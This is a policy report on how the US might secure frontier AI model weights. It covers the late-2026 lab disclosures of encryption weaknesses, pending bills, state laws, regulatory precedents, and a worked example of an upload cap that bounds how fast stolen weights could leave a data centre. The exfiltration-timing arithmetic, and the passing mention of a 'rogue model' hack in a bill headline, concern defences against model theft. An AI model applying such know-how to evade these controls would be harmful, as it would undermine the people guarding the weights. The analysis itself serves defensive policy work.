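Six AI companies also made their own promises in a voluntary accord they signed with Trump on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Five days later Trump put his Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office among the other members, but nobody from Commerce. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its task is to consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others.

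Clayton's appointment moved the coordination of AI policy towards the intelligence agencies, something Cairncross had failed to do with his evaluation centre in May. The task force is still a political body with a broad brief, and the announcement gave it no power over how labs store weights. The civilian agencies also stayed involved in the technical work. In October the NSA joined NIST's AI centre and CISA in publishing advice on how organisations should prepare for and manage incidents involving AI.

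### The encryption findings

The new arrangement faced its first public crisis at the end of November. It concerned two separate discoveries, which many people confused.

Anthropic announced the first on 30 November. Its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new encryption standards that NIST had adopted to withstand quantum computers. The attack did not affect current encryption. Independent cryptographers found that the method needed far more computing power than known attacks that are already impractical, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

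The second discovery remains largely secret. On 2 December the NSA urged everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries about cryptography already in use. The warning did not name the companies or the algorithms. On the same day the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said jointly that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

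The NSA's guidance told operators of national security systems to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved for them, some of which protect websites and cryptocurrencies. But as *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out, it did not claim that anyone had broken those methods. Readers struggled to reconcile the two messages. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts could not tell how serious the threat was. A US official felt the need to tell them that people did not have to hoard food.

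On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's new standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's earlier paper. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

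Both firms now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. The federal deadlines for the government's most important systems are 2030 and 2031, so the firms evidently take their findings seriously.

NIST, a civilian agency, ran the open contest that produced most of the new standards for addressing the danger, but it did not sign the statement that explained the danger.

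RAND's output limit protects weights because they are enormous, but a written account of how to break a cipher would fit in a megabyte and could be stolen almost at once. A lab that discovers such a method has to guard a short document and the people who understand it, as well as the model that could find it again. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but did not explain how.

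### Pause requests and models held back

The next day, VandeHei (2026) gave a fuller account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, which reports that the administration and the labs had been talking since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The labs had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every lab agreed.

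VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" in something like "a secret regulatory regime".

The article names no sources for any of this. Official statements confirm that more than one company disclosed discoveries, and the companies' statement confirms that they discussed disclosure with the government. None of these statements mentions a request to pause. The companies did write that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, a view they took from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. A lab might argue this if it had been asked to slow down, but it is also a common defence of publishing security research.

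The claim about rejected models has less support. VandeHei does not identify the models, the reasons or the legal power that officials used. "Pulled back" might include Mythos and Fable, whose withdrawal in June was public. Under Executive Order 14409 the government can only make voluntary requests. But a lab that had watched Commerce act against Anthropic would know that the government could also apply pressure through export law or its contracts, and may find such requests hard to refuse.

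If the account is accurate, the arrangement resembles the voluntary review of academic cryptography in the 1980s, but with fewer protections. That scheme had an appeal panel, and nobody has described an equivalent for a lab that objects to a pause.

The account also gives CAISI a larger role than the June directives would suggest, since the labs reportedly took their findings to the civilian centre as well as to the NSA. They may have done so because CAISI's staff already tested their models. If so, those working relationships had outlasted the instruction that Trump cancelled.

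### Arguments over a secret test

The objection most relevant to the June order is that one agency sets the threshold and probably applies it too. A lab cannot check whether the NSA held a competitor to the same standard or changed the threshold after seeing a result. Outsiders had a similar problem with DES, which the NSA helped to evaluate after working on it.

The NSA has other interests in the outcome. It buys and uses advanced models, and a lower threshold would bring more of them to the government before anyone else outside the lab had them. It also breaks foreign codes, so a newly discovered weakness in encryption is useful to it until foreign targets fix their systems. If VandeHei is right about the timing, the labs' reports reached the agency months before the public warning. No evidence suggests that the NSA used the delay to exploit the weaknesses, and VandeHei reports that it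 issued the warning sooner than the companies expected.

Defenders reply that only the NSA can do the work. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models by attacking them and to handle an encryption emergency. The agency's site at Fort Meade employs tens of thousands of people, while CAISI has a small team and budget. This argument is strongest for cryptography, where an expert may need to know which attacks governments have already secretly discovered. It is less convincing for AI testing in general, where CAISI has its own record and Congress could narrow the gap by giving it more money. Outside experts also judged Anthropic's first discovery once they could read it.

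The other defence of secrecy is that openness would help China. Publishing the test questions would give attackers worked problems and let developers train their models to pass. The threshold might reveal which cyber abilities worry the NSA, and so where American defences are weak. If foreign spies learned that a particular lab had a model capable of breaking encryption, they would know whose weights to steal first.

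These are good reasons to hide the questions, the results and the technical details of a discovery, but not to hide how many models the government has stopped, which official decides or how a company can appeal. VandeHei, who approves of the NSA's role, could not work out why the administration kept the heavier regulation quiet. A middle course is possible, since the Computer Security Act let the president overrule a civilian standard but required a public notice. The confusion of early December suggests that secrecy also harms security, because people cannot easily decide what to fix first if they do not know what is wrong.

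A rule on storing weights would be much harder to keep secret. A model test involves a few cleared specialists on each side, whereas engineers, guards and suppliers at every lab would have to follow a storage rule. By December no such rule existed, and the labs still decided for themselves how to guard their weights. But an agency that can delay a model's release has influence even without a formal rule. A lab waiting for the NSA's verdict has a strong reason to take its security advice too, even though section 4(c) of NSPM-11 leaves that choice to the company.

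## Proposals now on the table, and the arrangements they copy

By early December 2026, Congress had several proposals before it that would limit the labs' discretion over how they guard their weights, but none had become law. Most would put a civilian department in charge, and most deal far more with testing models than with guarding them.

### Three plans for a regulator in the Commerce Department

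*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious plans: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require outside evaluation of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest rule on weights. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan led the original July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers would have to publish. Each framework would have to cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The duty would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue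 and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

A lab would have to follow the framework it published, so breaking a promise about its servers would be illegal. The bill sets no security level, so the Under Secretary's regulations would determine how strict that promise must be. The bill's rule-making section does not mention NIST or the NSA, but it does require public notice and comment, which Glickman had found missing from NSDD-145.

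Private firms would do the checking. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own framework. The biggest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a verification organisation licensed by Commerce, which would judge whether the framework is good enough and report to Commerce at least every six months. An auditor might find that a lab had kept its promise about its weights, but only the licensed verifier would have to object if that promise was weak.

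The verifier would look for catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition would cover a theft that helped terrorists build a weapon, but probably not one that only helped a Chinese company catch up. Preventing that second kind of theft is one of the main reasons to guard the weights.

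The bill treats any theft of weights as a "critical safety incident", whether or not it harms anyone. A lab would have 72 hours to tell Commerce once it had good reason to believe weights had been stolen. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who joined the scheme could sue over breaches of these duties for up to $1 million per violation per day. A year-long breach could cost $365 million, about 11 per cent of what the smallest of the biggest developers spends on AI in an average year.

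The bill would let labs black out details that would help an attacker when they publish their security plans, but they would have to send Commerce the full text. Commerce would then hold a collection of plans that thieves would want. The bill's audit rules are more cautious, since a lab could make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take copies.

Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that officials could suspend a model's development or deployment, and that the July text would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not joined, would leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three plans, with no binding federal safety standards.

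Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent verifiers to evaluate it. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill would license models but does not cover how they are stored. A check before release also comes late for preventing theft, because a thief can take the weights as soon as the lab has trained them, and labs often use a model internally before announcing it.

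The SAFE AI Act would reach models earlier, with government evaluators working inside the companies and testing models before any use, including internal use. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a draft text on 2 December. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and CAISI could limit how fast a lab's models improve. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties but do not mention weights. Because the evaluators would already be on site, they could also check security if the law required it. Most of the draft would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency powers would start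 almost immediately.

All three plans depend on a department that has few people for the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal rules, warns that a testing requirement constrains labs only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new models. It also questions the use of private assessors. With only about five frontier labs, government staff might work faster and more independently than a new industry of assessors. The same reasoning applies to security inspections, for which private firms would also have to recruit people who understand foreign intelligence services.

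Cybersecurity Dive reports that an earlier House draft would instead have told GAO, the congressional auditor, to examine the measures that protect weights. GAO does not answer to the president, so it could publish criticism that an administration would rather avoid, but it has no power to punish a company.

### Proposals that give security agencies a larger part

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the bill would make developers give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The agency would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

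The bill would make the voluntary access under Executive Order 14409 mandatory, but it is a rule about testing. As Mills describes it, the bill would not require labs to take any security measures. It would also take the NSA beyond its expertise in cyberattacks. The Energy Department has the government's main expertise in radiological weapons and already tests Anthropic's models for that risk.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give authority to a different department, Homeland Security. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that the department could order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Penalties would reach $20 million per violation. Such an order would not stop a thief from running a stolen copy.

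A Senate bill from Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, deals with theft directly. PYMNTS reports that it calls for an AI security guide with procedures to protect weights, reduce insider threats, control network access and counter espionage. The NSA would have to report on the guidelines to the congressional intelligence committees within 180 days and again a year later. The guide would cover more ways into a lab than the FRONTIER Act's single phrase, but nobody would have to follow it unless a law or contract referred to it.

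*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy outline of November 2026, would involve both civilian and intelligence agencies and explicitly aims to protect models from theft. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level needs, and would publish the levels within six months. The levels imitate the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

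A team of federal examiners would then work inside the leading labs with full access to buildings and models. They would test whether each model's safeguards suited its risk and protected it from theft and misuse. Under the outline, they would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. This addresses part of the 1980s fear that security officials would end up watching what people read.

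The outline does not say which agency would employ the examiners or settle a disagreement between NIST and the intelligence agencies, and Trump's AI Action Plan left the same question open. The outline's penalties concern AI for military and intelligence missions, so a commercial lab that failed an inspection would face no clear punishment.

Congress may pass none of these plans, and some writers want the president to act instead. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published by the law and policy site Just Security, argues that Washington should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility and not as a business decision for the companies. A president can act faster than Congress. Officials could put security terms into government contracts, attach them to export licences or use the Defense Production Act to demand reports, as Biden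 did in 2023. But each of these powers covers only some labs or some conduct, and the next president can reverse the policy, as happened to Biden's reporting order after less than 15 months.

The White House has already begun pressing labs without a new statute. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors may or may not examine how a lab stores its weights.

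### State laws that already mention security

Three states have passed laws while Congress debates. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes and transfers. The FRONTIER Act's wording on weights closely resembles California's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When the California and New York laws were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that each would make developers explain their security measures publicly. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026.

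These laws require a developer to have a plan and follow it, but none sets a minimum such as SL3. A developer that published modest security measures and carried them out would comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among regulators around published safety frameworks, so a federal law may well take the same approach.

Enforcement falls mostly to state attorneys general. Those of California and New York can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York is also setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, making it the first of the three states to have outsiders routinely check whether a lab has done what it promised.

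A state attorney general can check whether a lab follows its published framework, but would find it much harder to judge whether that framework would stop a foreign intelligence service, because states have no intelligence services of their own and few officials cleared to read classified federal information.

The states' reporting rules have a larger gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death or injury. A spy agency that copied a model and used it quietly might cause no such harm for years, and the lab would not have to report the theft under those definitions. The FRONTIER Act's July text closes this gap, in what is probably its most useful provision on weights.

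### RAND's study of seven compliance regimes

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), a RAND team, looked for lessons from the many industries that already have to meet security rules. They studied seven American compliance regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies, interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity, and reviewed published research.

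The team found that an effective regime needs a leader with authority and expertise, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Regimes that neglected one of these had less compliance and more gaps in security. It also helped to match requirements to each company's risk and resources, and to give the companies a say in designing them.

Most current proposals are incomplete by this test. Kelly's guide has no enforcement, the state laws have no common requirement, and the November outline has no clear leader. The Computer Security Act of 1987 was also weak on enforcement.

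Mitch and colleagues then worked out four options for AI and rated each one.

| Option | Who leads | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | A new institute in Commerce, created by Congress | High | High | High |
| Approval to sell AI to the government | The General Services Administration, through an extension of FedRAMP | Medium | Medium | Medium |
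| Industry certification | A consortium of companies and other interested parties | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Companies, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements based on the case studies and interviews, not measurements of how many thefts each arrangement prevented. Mitch and colleagues do not recommend one arrangement over the others. They advise that strict government standards may be justified if officials believe frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that a milder view of the risk supports the lighter options.

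The strictest option is the most relevant to the choice of agency because it puts a civilian institute in charge but calls for protection against state attackers. In an earlier study, RAND thought labs would need the national security agencies to achieve that level of protection. The institute would approve each lab's security plan, inspect in person and arrange for government teams to attempt break-ins. It could order repairs, impose rising penalties and suspend a company's operations. The FRONTIER Act puts a similar body in charge but gives most of the checking to private firms.

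Requiring labs to get approval before selling to the government would be quicker to start, since the budget office could create the requirement without a new law. But a lab could escape it by giving up federal business. Labs have large commercial markets, so they could credibly threaten to do this, and the team expected officials to soften the rules to keep them from leaving.

### Guarding government secrets inside private companies

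The Defense Department already supervises security at thousands of private firms. Its National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush established in January 1993, covers companies that need classified information for their government work.

A company can join only if an agency or an existing contractor sponsors it for a facility clearance. Officials from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then check who owns the company and whether a foreign government could influence it. They also vet its senior managers and the employees who will handle secrets. The company has to appoint a security officer, run an insider-threat programme and report suspicious approaches. DCSA staff visit to review its security, and a company that leaves serious faults uncorrected can lose its clearance and the contracts that depend on it.

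This programme suggests DCSA as a candidate, one that the debate mostly overlooks. DCSA belongs to the Defense Department and knows how foreign spies recruit employees, but it does not intercept foreign communications or break into foreign computers, so it has much less reason than the NSA to keep a software flaw secret. The programme is also overseen by a civilian body, the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives.

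The programme would not cover most frontier weights without a change in the law. The president's order on classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. That generally excludes models that companies build with their own money, although a copy installed on a classified network would be covered. Congress could extend the programme, or the government could write similar terms into contracts.

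Copying the programme's staff rules would be a serious burden for the labs, because only US citizens can normally hold a security clearance and labs employ many foreign researchers. Some could work without access to the weights, but RAND's experts disagreed about how far a lab could cut that access. Clearances also have a mixed record. Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, who both took classified material, held clearances and worked for a contractor in the programme.

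### Inspectors who stay on site

Several of the new plans would place officials inside the labs permanently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a civilian agency, has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site with an operating reactor. They walk through the plant, read its logs and watch how the staff deal with faults. The commission has traditionally moved them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

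Separate NRC teams test the guards by having mock attackers try to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. The commission orders the plant to fix any weaknesses the tests reveal. NRC rules define the attacker that a plant must be able to defeat. The public can read a general description, while plant managers receive the details, such as the attackers' numbers and weapons, in confidence. The NRC uses reports from the intelligence agencies to update the description.

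The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the best American precedent for a civilian agency enforcing a partly secret security standard. It shows that a rule based on intelligence need not come from an intelligence agency, which removes one argument for the NSA. But the precedent is weaker at the highest security levels, because NRC rules do not require nuclear plants to protect themselves against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The US government takes responsibility for that defence. Under RAND's SL4 and SL5, a lab would have to withstand such attackers itself, although it would need to prevent theft, not repel a military assault.

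Bank supervision is a closer comparison because banks, like AI labs, rely on office work and computers. At the largest banks, teams from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examine internal records throughout the year. They can demand changes confidentially, so that a warning doesn't start a run on the bank. Secrecy would also help a lab, because a published flaw would show attackers where to try. If a bank does not respond, the regulators can issue public orders and fines.

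Bank supervision has also had failures. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had done so little before the financial crisis. He found they were too deferential to the banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The examiners had seen much of what was wrong, but their superiors were slow to force the bank to fix it. Inspectors at a frontier lab would face the same pressures, and many might hope to work there later.

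### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

Nuclear companies fund a second set of inspectors themselves. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the companies' chief executives, so a poor grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers. It can also raise the plant's insurance costs.

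The system gives inspectors practical knowledge that a government office would find hard to keep. Plant staff may also admit mistakes more readily to a visiting engineer than to a regulator. RAND's option of industry certification has the same appeal, and it could start with the Frontier Model Forum.

INPO worked in conditions that AI companies lack. Its founders believed that another accident anywhere could close every nuclear plant in the country, and most power companies then had regional monopolies, so they could share methods without losing customers. Frontier labs compete directly, so a lab might benefit if a theft embarrassed a rival, and it would hesitate to let a competitor's engineers study its servers. A power company that ignored INPO's advice would also soon have to deal with the NRC, which can shut down a reactor, whereas a lab that ignored an industry inspector today would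 have no regulator to fear. INPO is therefore a good argument for adding industry inspectors to a government regime, but not for relying on them alone.

### Britain's public arm of an intelligence agency

Britain kept its defensive experts inside an intelligence agency and made them more visible. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began work in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications much as the NSA does. The government combined GCHQ's information security staff with several smaller bodies and gave the new centre an office in London, away from GCHQ's guarded headquarters in Cheltenham. The NCSC publishes advice, helps victims of serious attacks and uses GCHQ's secret sources to warn companies.

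The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) mostly leaves enforcement to other bodies. Regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services, such as electricity and water, to manage their cyber risks. Civilian regulators for each sector check compliance and can impose fines of up to £17 million, with the NCSC as their technical adviser. A company can therefore ask the NCSC for help without involving the regulator that inspects it. Britain tests frontier models at a separate body, the AI Security Institute, which is part of its technology department.

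The conflict between spying and defence remains, because GCHQ still decides whether to report a software flaw or keep it for its hackers. In 2018 it published an outline of how it chooses. Under that process, the head of the NCSC chairs the committee that handles difficult cases, which gives the defenders more influence, but GCHQ's director and the Foreign Secretary can still take the final decision.

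GCHQ's own security arm also promoted a disputed standard before the NCSC opened, a method of encrypting telephone calls in which a network operator holds a master key. In 2016 Steven Murdoch, a researcher at University College London, warned that whoever held this key could decrypt calls. GCHQ replied that organisations needed this access for legitimate reasons, such as investigating staff misconduct, and denied that it was a backdoor. Unlike the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, the feature was visible in the published design, so buyers could at least decide whether they wanted it.

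### Germany's civilian agency with intelligence roots

Germany separated information security from foreign intelligence collection in 1991. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grew out of the cipher office of the Federal Intelligence Service, the country's foreign intelligence agency, but Parliament placed the new office under the Interior Ministry. This went further than the split that Obama's review group proposed for the NSA, which would have kept the agency's defensive mission in the Defense Department.

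The BSI has become a regulator as well as an adviser. Since 2015, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious incidents to it and prove regularly that their security is up to date. A December 2025 law raised the number of organisations it supervises from about 4,500 to nearly 30,000. The largest face fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

The BSI also approves encryption products for classified government information, which in the United States is the NSA's job. Its example shows that a civilian agency can do highly secret technical work if it starts with the right people and keeps enough of them. The BSI has well over a thousand employees and inherited experienced cryptologists, while the 1987 Act gave NBS neither a large staff nor such experts. The German example therefore supports a civilian regulator with a large staff more than it supports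 giving new duties to CAISI at its present size.

Moving the BSI did not make it fully independent. The Interior Ministry also oversees the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, which sometimes want to break into suspects' devices. In 2015 German journalists published internal documents indicating that BSI staff had helped the police develop software for secretly searching computers. In 2022 the interior minister removed the BSI's president after a satirical television programme questioned his links to an association with Russian contacts. A civilian regulator of frontier labs in the Commerce Department would have a similar problem, because the department also promotes American AI exports and the president can dismiss its secretary at will.

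### Who would do each task

The table compares the main proposals, and the arrangements they copy, by who performs each of the four tasks of securing weights. "Not specified" means that a proposal's published descriptions don't assign the task to anyone.

| Design | Writes the standard | Checks compliance | Punishes a breach | Passes on threat intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Labs, within minimum rules from Commerce | Private auditors; licensed verifiers at the biggest labs | Federal and state attorneys general, through the courts | Not specified; labs report thefts to Commerce |
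| MONITOR Act | Commerce, for releasing models | Independent verifiers | Commerce, by refusing approval | Not specified |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce, for model safety | Government evaluators inside labs | Commerce, through blocked releases; civil penalties | Not specified |
| American AI Security Act | Nobody, for weights | NSA, for dangerous abilities only | Not specified | Not specified |
| November framework | NIST with energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies | Federal examiners inside labs | Not specified for commercial AI | Intelligence agencies help set the hazard levels |
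| California and New York laws | Labs | State officials | State attorneys general | Nobody |
| RAND's strictest option | New institute in Commerce | Government inspectors and break-in teams | The institute | Not specified |
| US industrial security | Defense Department, with other agencies | DCSA | DCSA, by withdrawing a clearance | DCSA and the agencies that issue contracts |
| US nuclear plants | NRC | NRC residents and mock attackers; INPO | NRC | Intelligence agencies, through the NRC |
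| Britain, essential services | Sector regulators, advised by the NCSC | Sector regulators | Sector regulators | NCSC |
| Germany, critical infrastructure | BSI and industry bodies | BSI, using outside auditors' evidence | BSI | BSI, with help from the intelligence services |

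## One security rule under each kind of agency

Suppose the government caps how fast data may leave the machines that hold a frontier model's weights. Somebody then has to set the limit, defend it, check that labs comply and punish those that don't. A civilian regulator, the NSA and a partnership of the two would each do this differently.

### How a cap on outgoing data works

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states the principle behind the cap. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. A hardware device on the outgoing line enforces the limit, so even an intruder who controls every computer behind it cannot send data faster than the cap allows.

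If the weights fill W bytes and the cap is r bytes per second, the shortest time in which a thief can copy them over the network is

t = W ÷ r

For a file of one terabyte, this gives

10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, at one megabyte a second

10^12 ÷ 10^4 = 10^8 seconds, or about three years, at ten kilobytes a second.

The cap prevents a theft only if the lab notices the thief within that time. Customers' traffic slows the thief by using part of the capacity, but the thief can speed up the theft by compressing the weights first or copying different parts from several places. A thief could copy the whole terabyte in 28 hours from ten data centres, each with its own cap of one megabyte a second. Copying a model one-tenth the size from a single data centre would take the same time.

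A very low cap would limit service to paying customers. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post from February 2024, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 was producing about two trillion tokens every six months. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 500 kilobytes a second, which fits under the higher cap but not the lower one. The post suggests placing a weaker model outside the secure machines to predict what the stronger one will write, so the secure machines send only corrections. Experiments with small models reduced the traffic to under one bit per token. At one bit, GPT-4's output would need about 16 kilobytes a second, still too much for the lower cap.

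The post gives a cap about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply stopping all thefts over the network, and about a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful defence. A later note is less optimistic because some new models were smaller. A cap also doesn't stop a thief who carries out a disk or uses the model where it is, and it does little to protect training methods.

Labs have begun to adopt such limits themselves. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. To set them, staff had to learn what data was leaving the company's systems, and Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time. OpenAI keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Outsiders cannot easily check such measures. *Anthropic is (probably) not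 meeting its RSP security commitments* disputes Anthropic's promise that it can resist corporate spies, including those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter version in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their draft would put the weights in isolated "weight enclaves" behind a hardware cap on data transfers, with each lab choosing the size of the cap. Staff would carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted disks. The researchers warn that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

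A government rule would work better if it set the minimum copying time, t, instead of one speed for every model. Each lab would calculate its own cap from the size of its weights, and the rule would not become obsolete when model sizes changed. The withdrawn export rule of January 2025 used a minimum of six months.

### Under a civilian regulator

In this version, Congress creates a regulator in the Commerce Department with power over how labs store weights, and NIST helps draft the technical text. NIST has written for private systems before, in SP 800-171, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024 version).

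The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how most agencies make binding rules. The regulator would publish a proposed minimum, say six months, and invite comments. Labs could submit traffic figures in confidence, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information from disclosure. Outside experts might point out that the draft ignored compression or allowed a separate cap at every site. The regulator would have to answer the important comments and explain its final choice.

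A lab could then sue. Courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would need to state plainly that the agency can set a cap.

Inspectors could test the device by trying to push data through it too fast, without reading any customer's messages. A lab could refuse to let them in without a warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need one if the owner objects, though they can get it by showing that the visit follows a neutral inspection plan. If a lab broke the rule, the regulator could ask a federal court to impose fines, like the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day. The regulator might not be able to impose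 them itself, because in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court required a jury trial for fines that a financial regulator had imposed through its own judges.

Making a rule this way often takes more than a year. An agency can skip public comment in an emergency, but it has to justify doing so if someone sues.

Not every civilian agency has to follow these steps. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export office from most of the APA, including public comment and the usual court review. If that office attached the cap to an export licence, a lab would have few of the protections people associate with civilian regulation.

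### Under the NSA

The NSA has no power to impose a cap on a lab's commercial servers. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who called voluntary review of models "the legal ceiling" for what the executive branch can do without Congress. He was discussing model tests, but a compulsory NSA storage rule would face at least the same obstacle.

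The Defense Department could put the cap into its contracts. The contract might refer to a classified number, and a lab that exceeded it could lose the work, but the cap would not bind a lab with no defence business. A contracted lab could take a dispute to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. The APA's comment requirement does not cover contracts, but procurement law requires public comment on general contract rules that significantly affect suppliers.

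Alternatively, Congress could give the NSA direct authority over the labs. The agency might still be able to issue rules without public comment, because the APA exempts rules that involve a "military or foreign affairs function". That exemption depends on the function rather than the agency performing it, so a lab could argue that guarding a commercial server is not a military function.

The NSA would probably start from its secret knowledge of foreign operations, such as how long a particular service usually goes undetected inside a network. If it discovered a new technique for hiding stolen data, it could tighten the cap within days. Its own staff could inspect the labs and attempt break-ins.

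A lab would struggle to prove the number wrong without seeing the reasoning behind it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court considered an order forcing a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site. It ruled that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, but not the classified evidence.

### Under a shared arrangement

Government security standards already combine public rules with numbers chosen by specialists. Many entries in NIST's catalogue of security controls contain blanks. One entry requires organisations to prevent data from leaving without permission and to test their defences at an interval they fill in. According to CNSS (2021), an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, civilian, defence and intelligence officials worked together on the common framework, which NIST published. The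 committee added a table of values to fill the blanks for national security systems.

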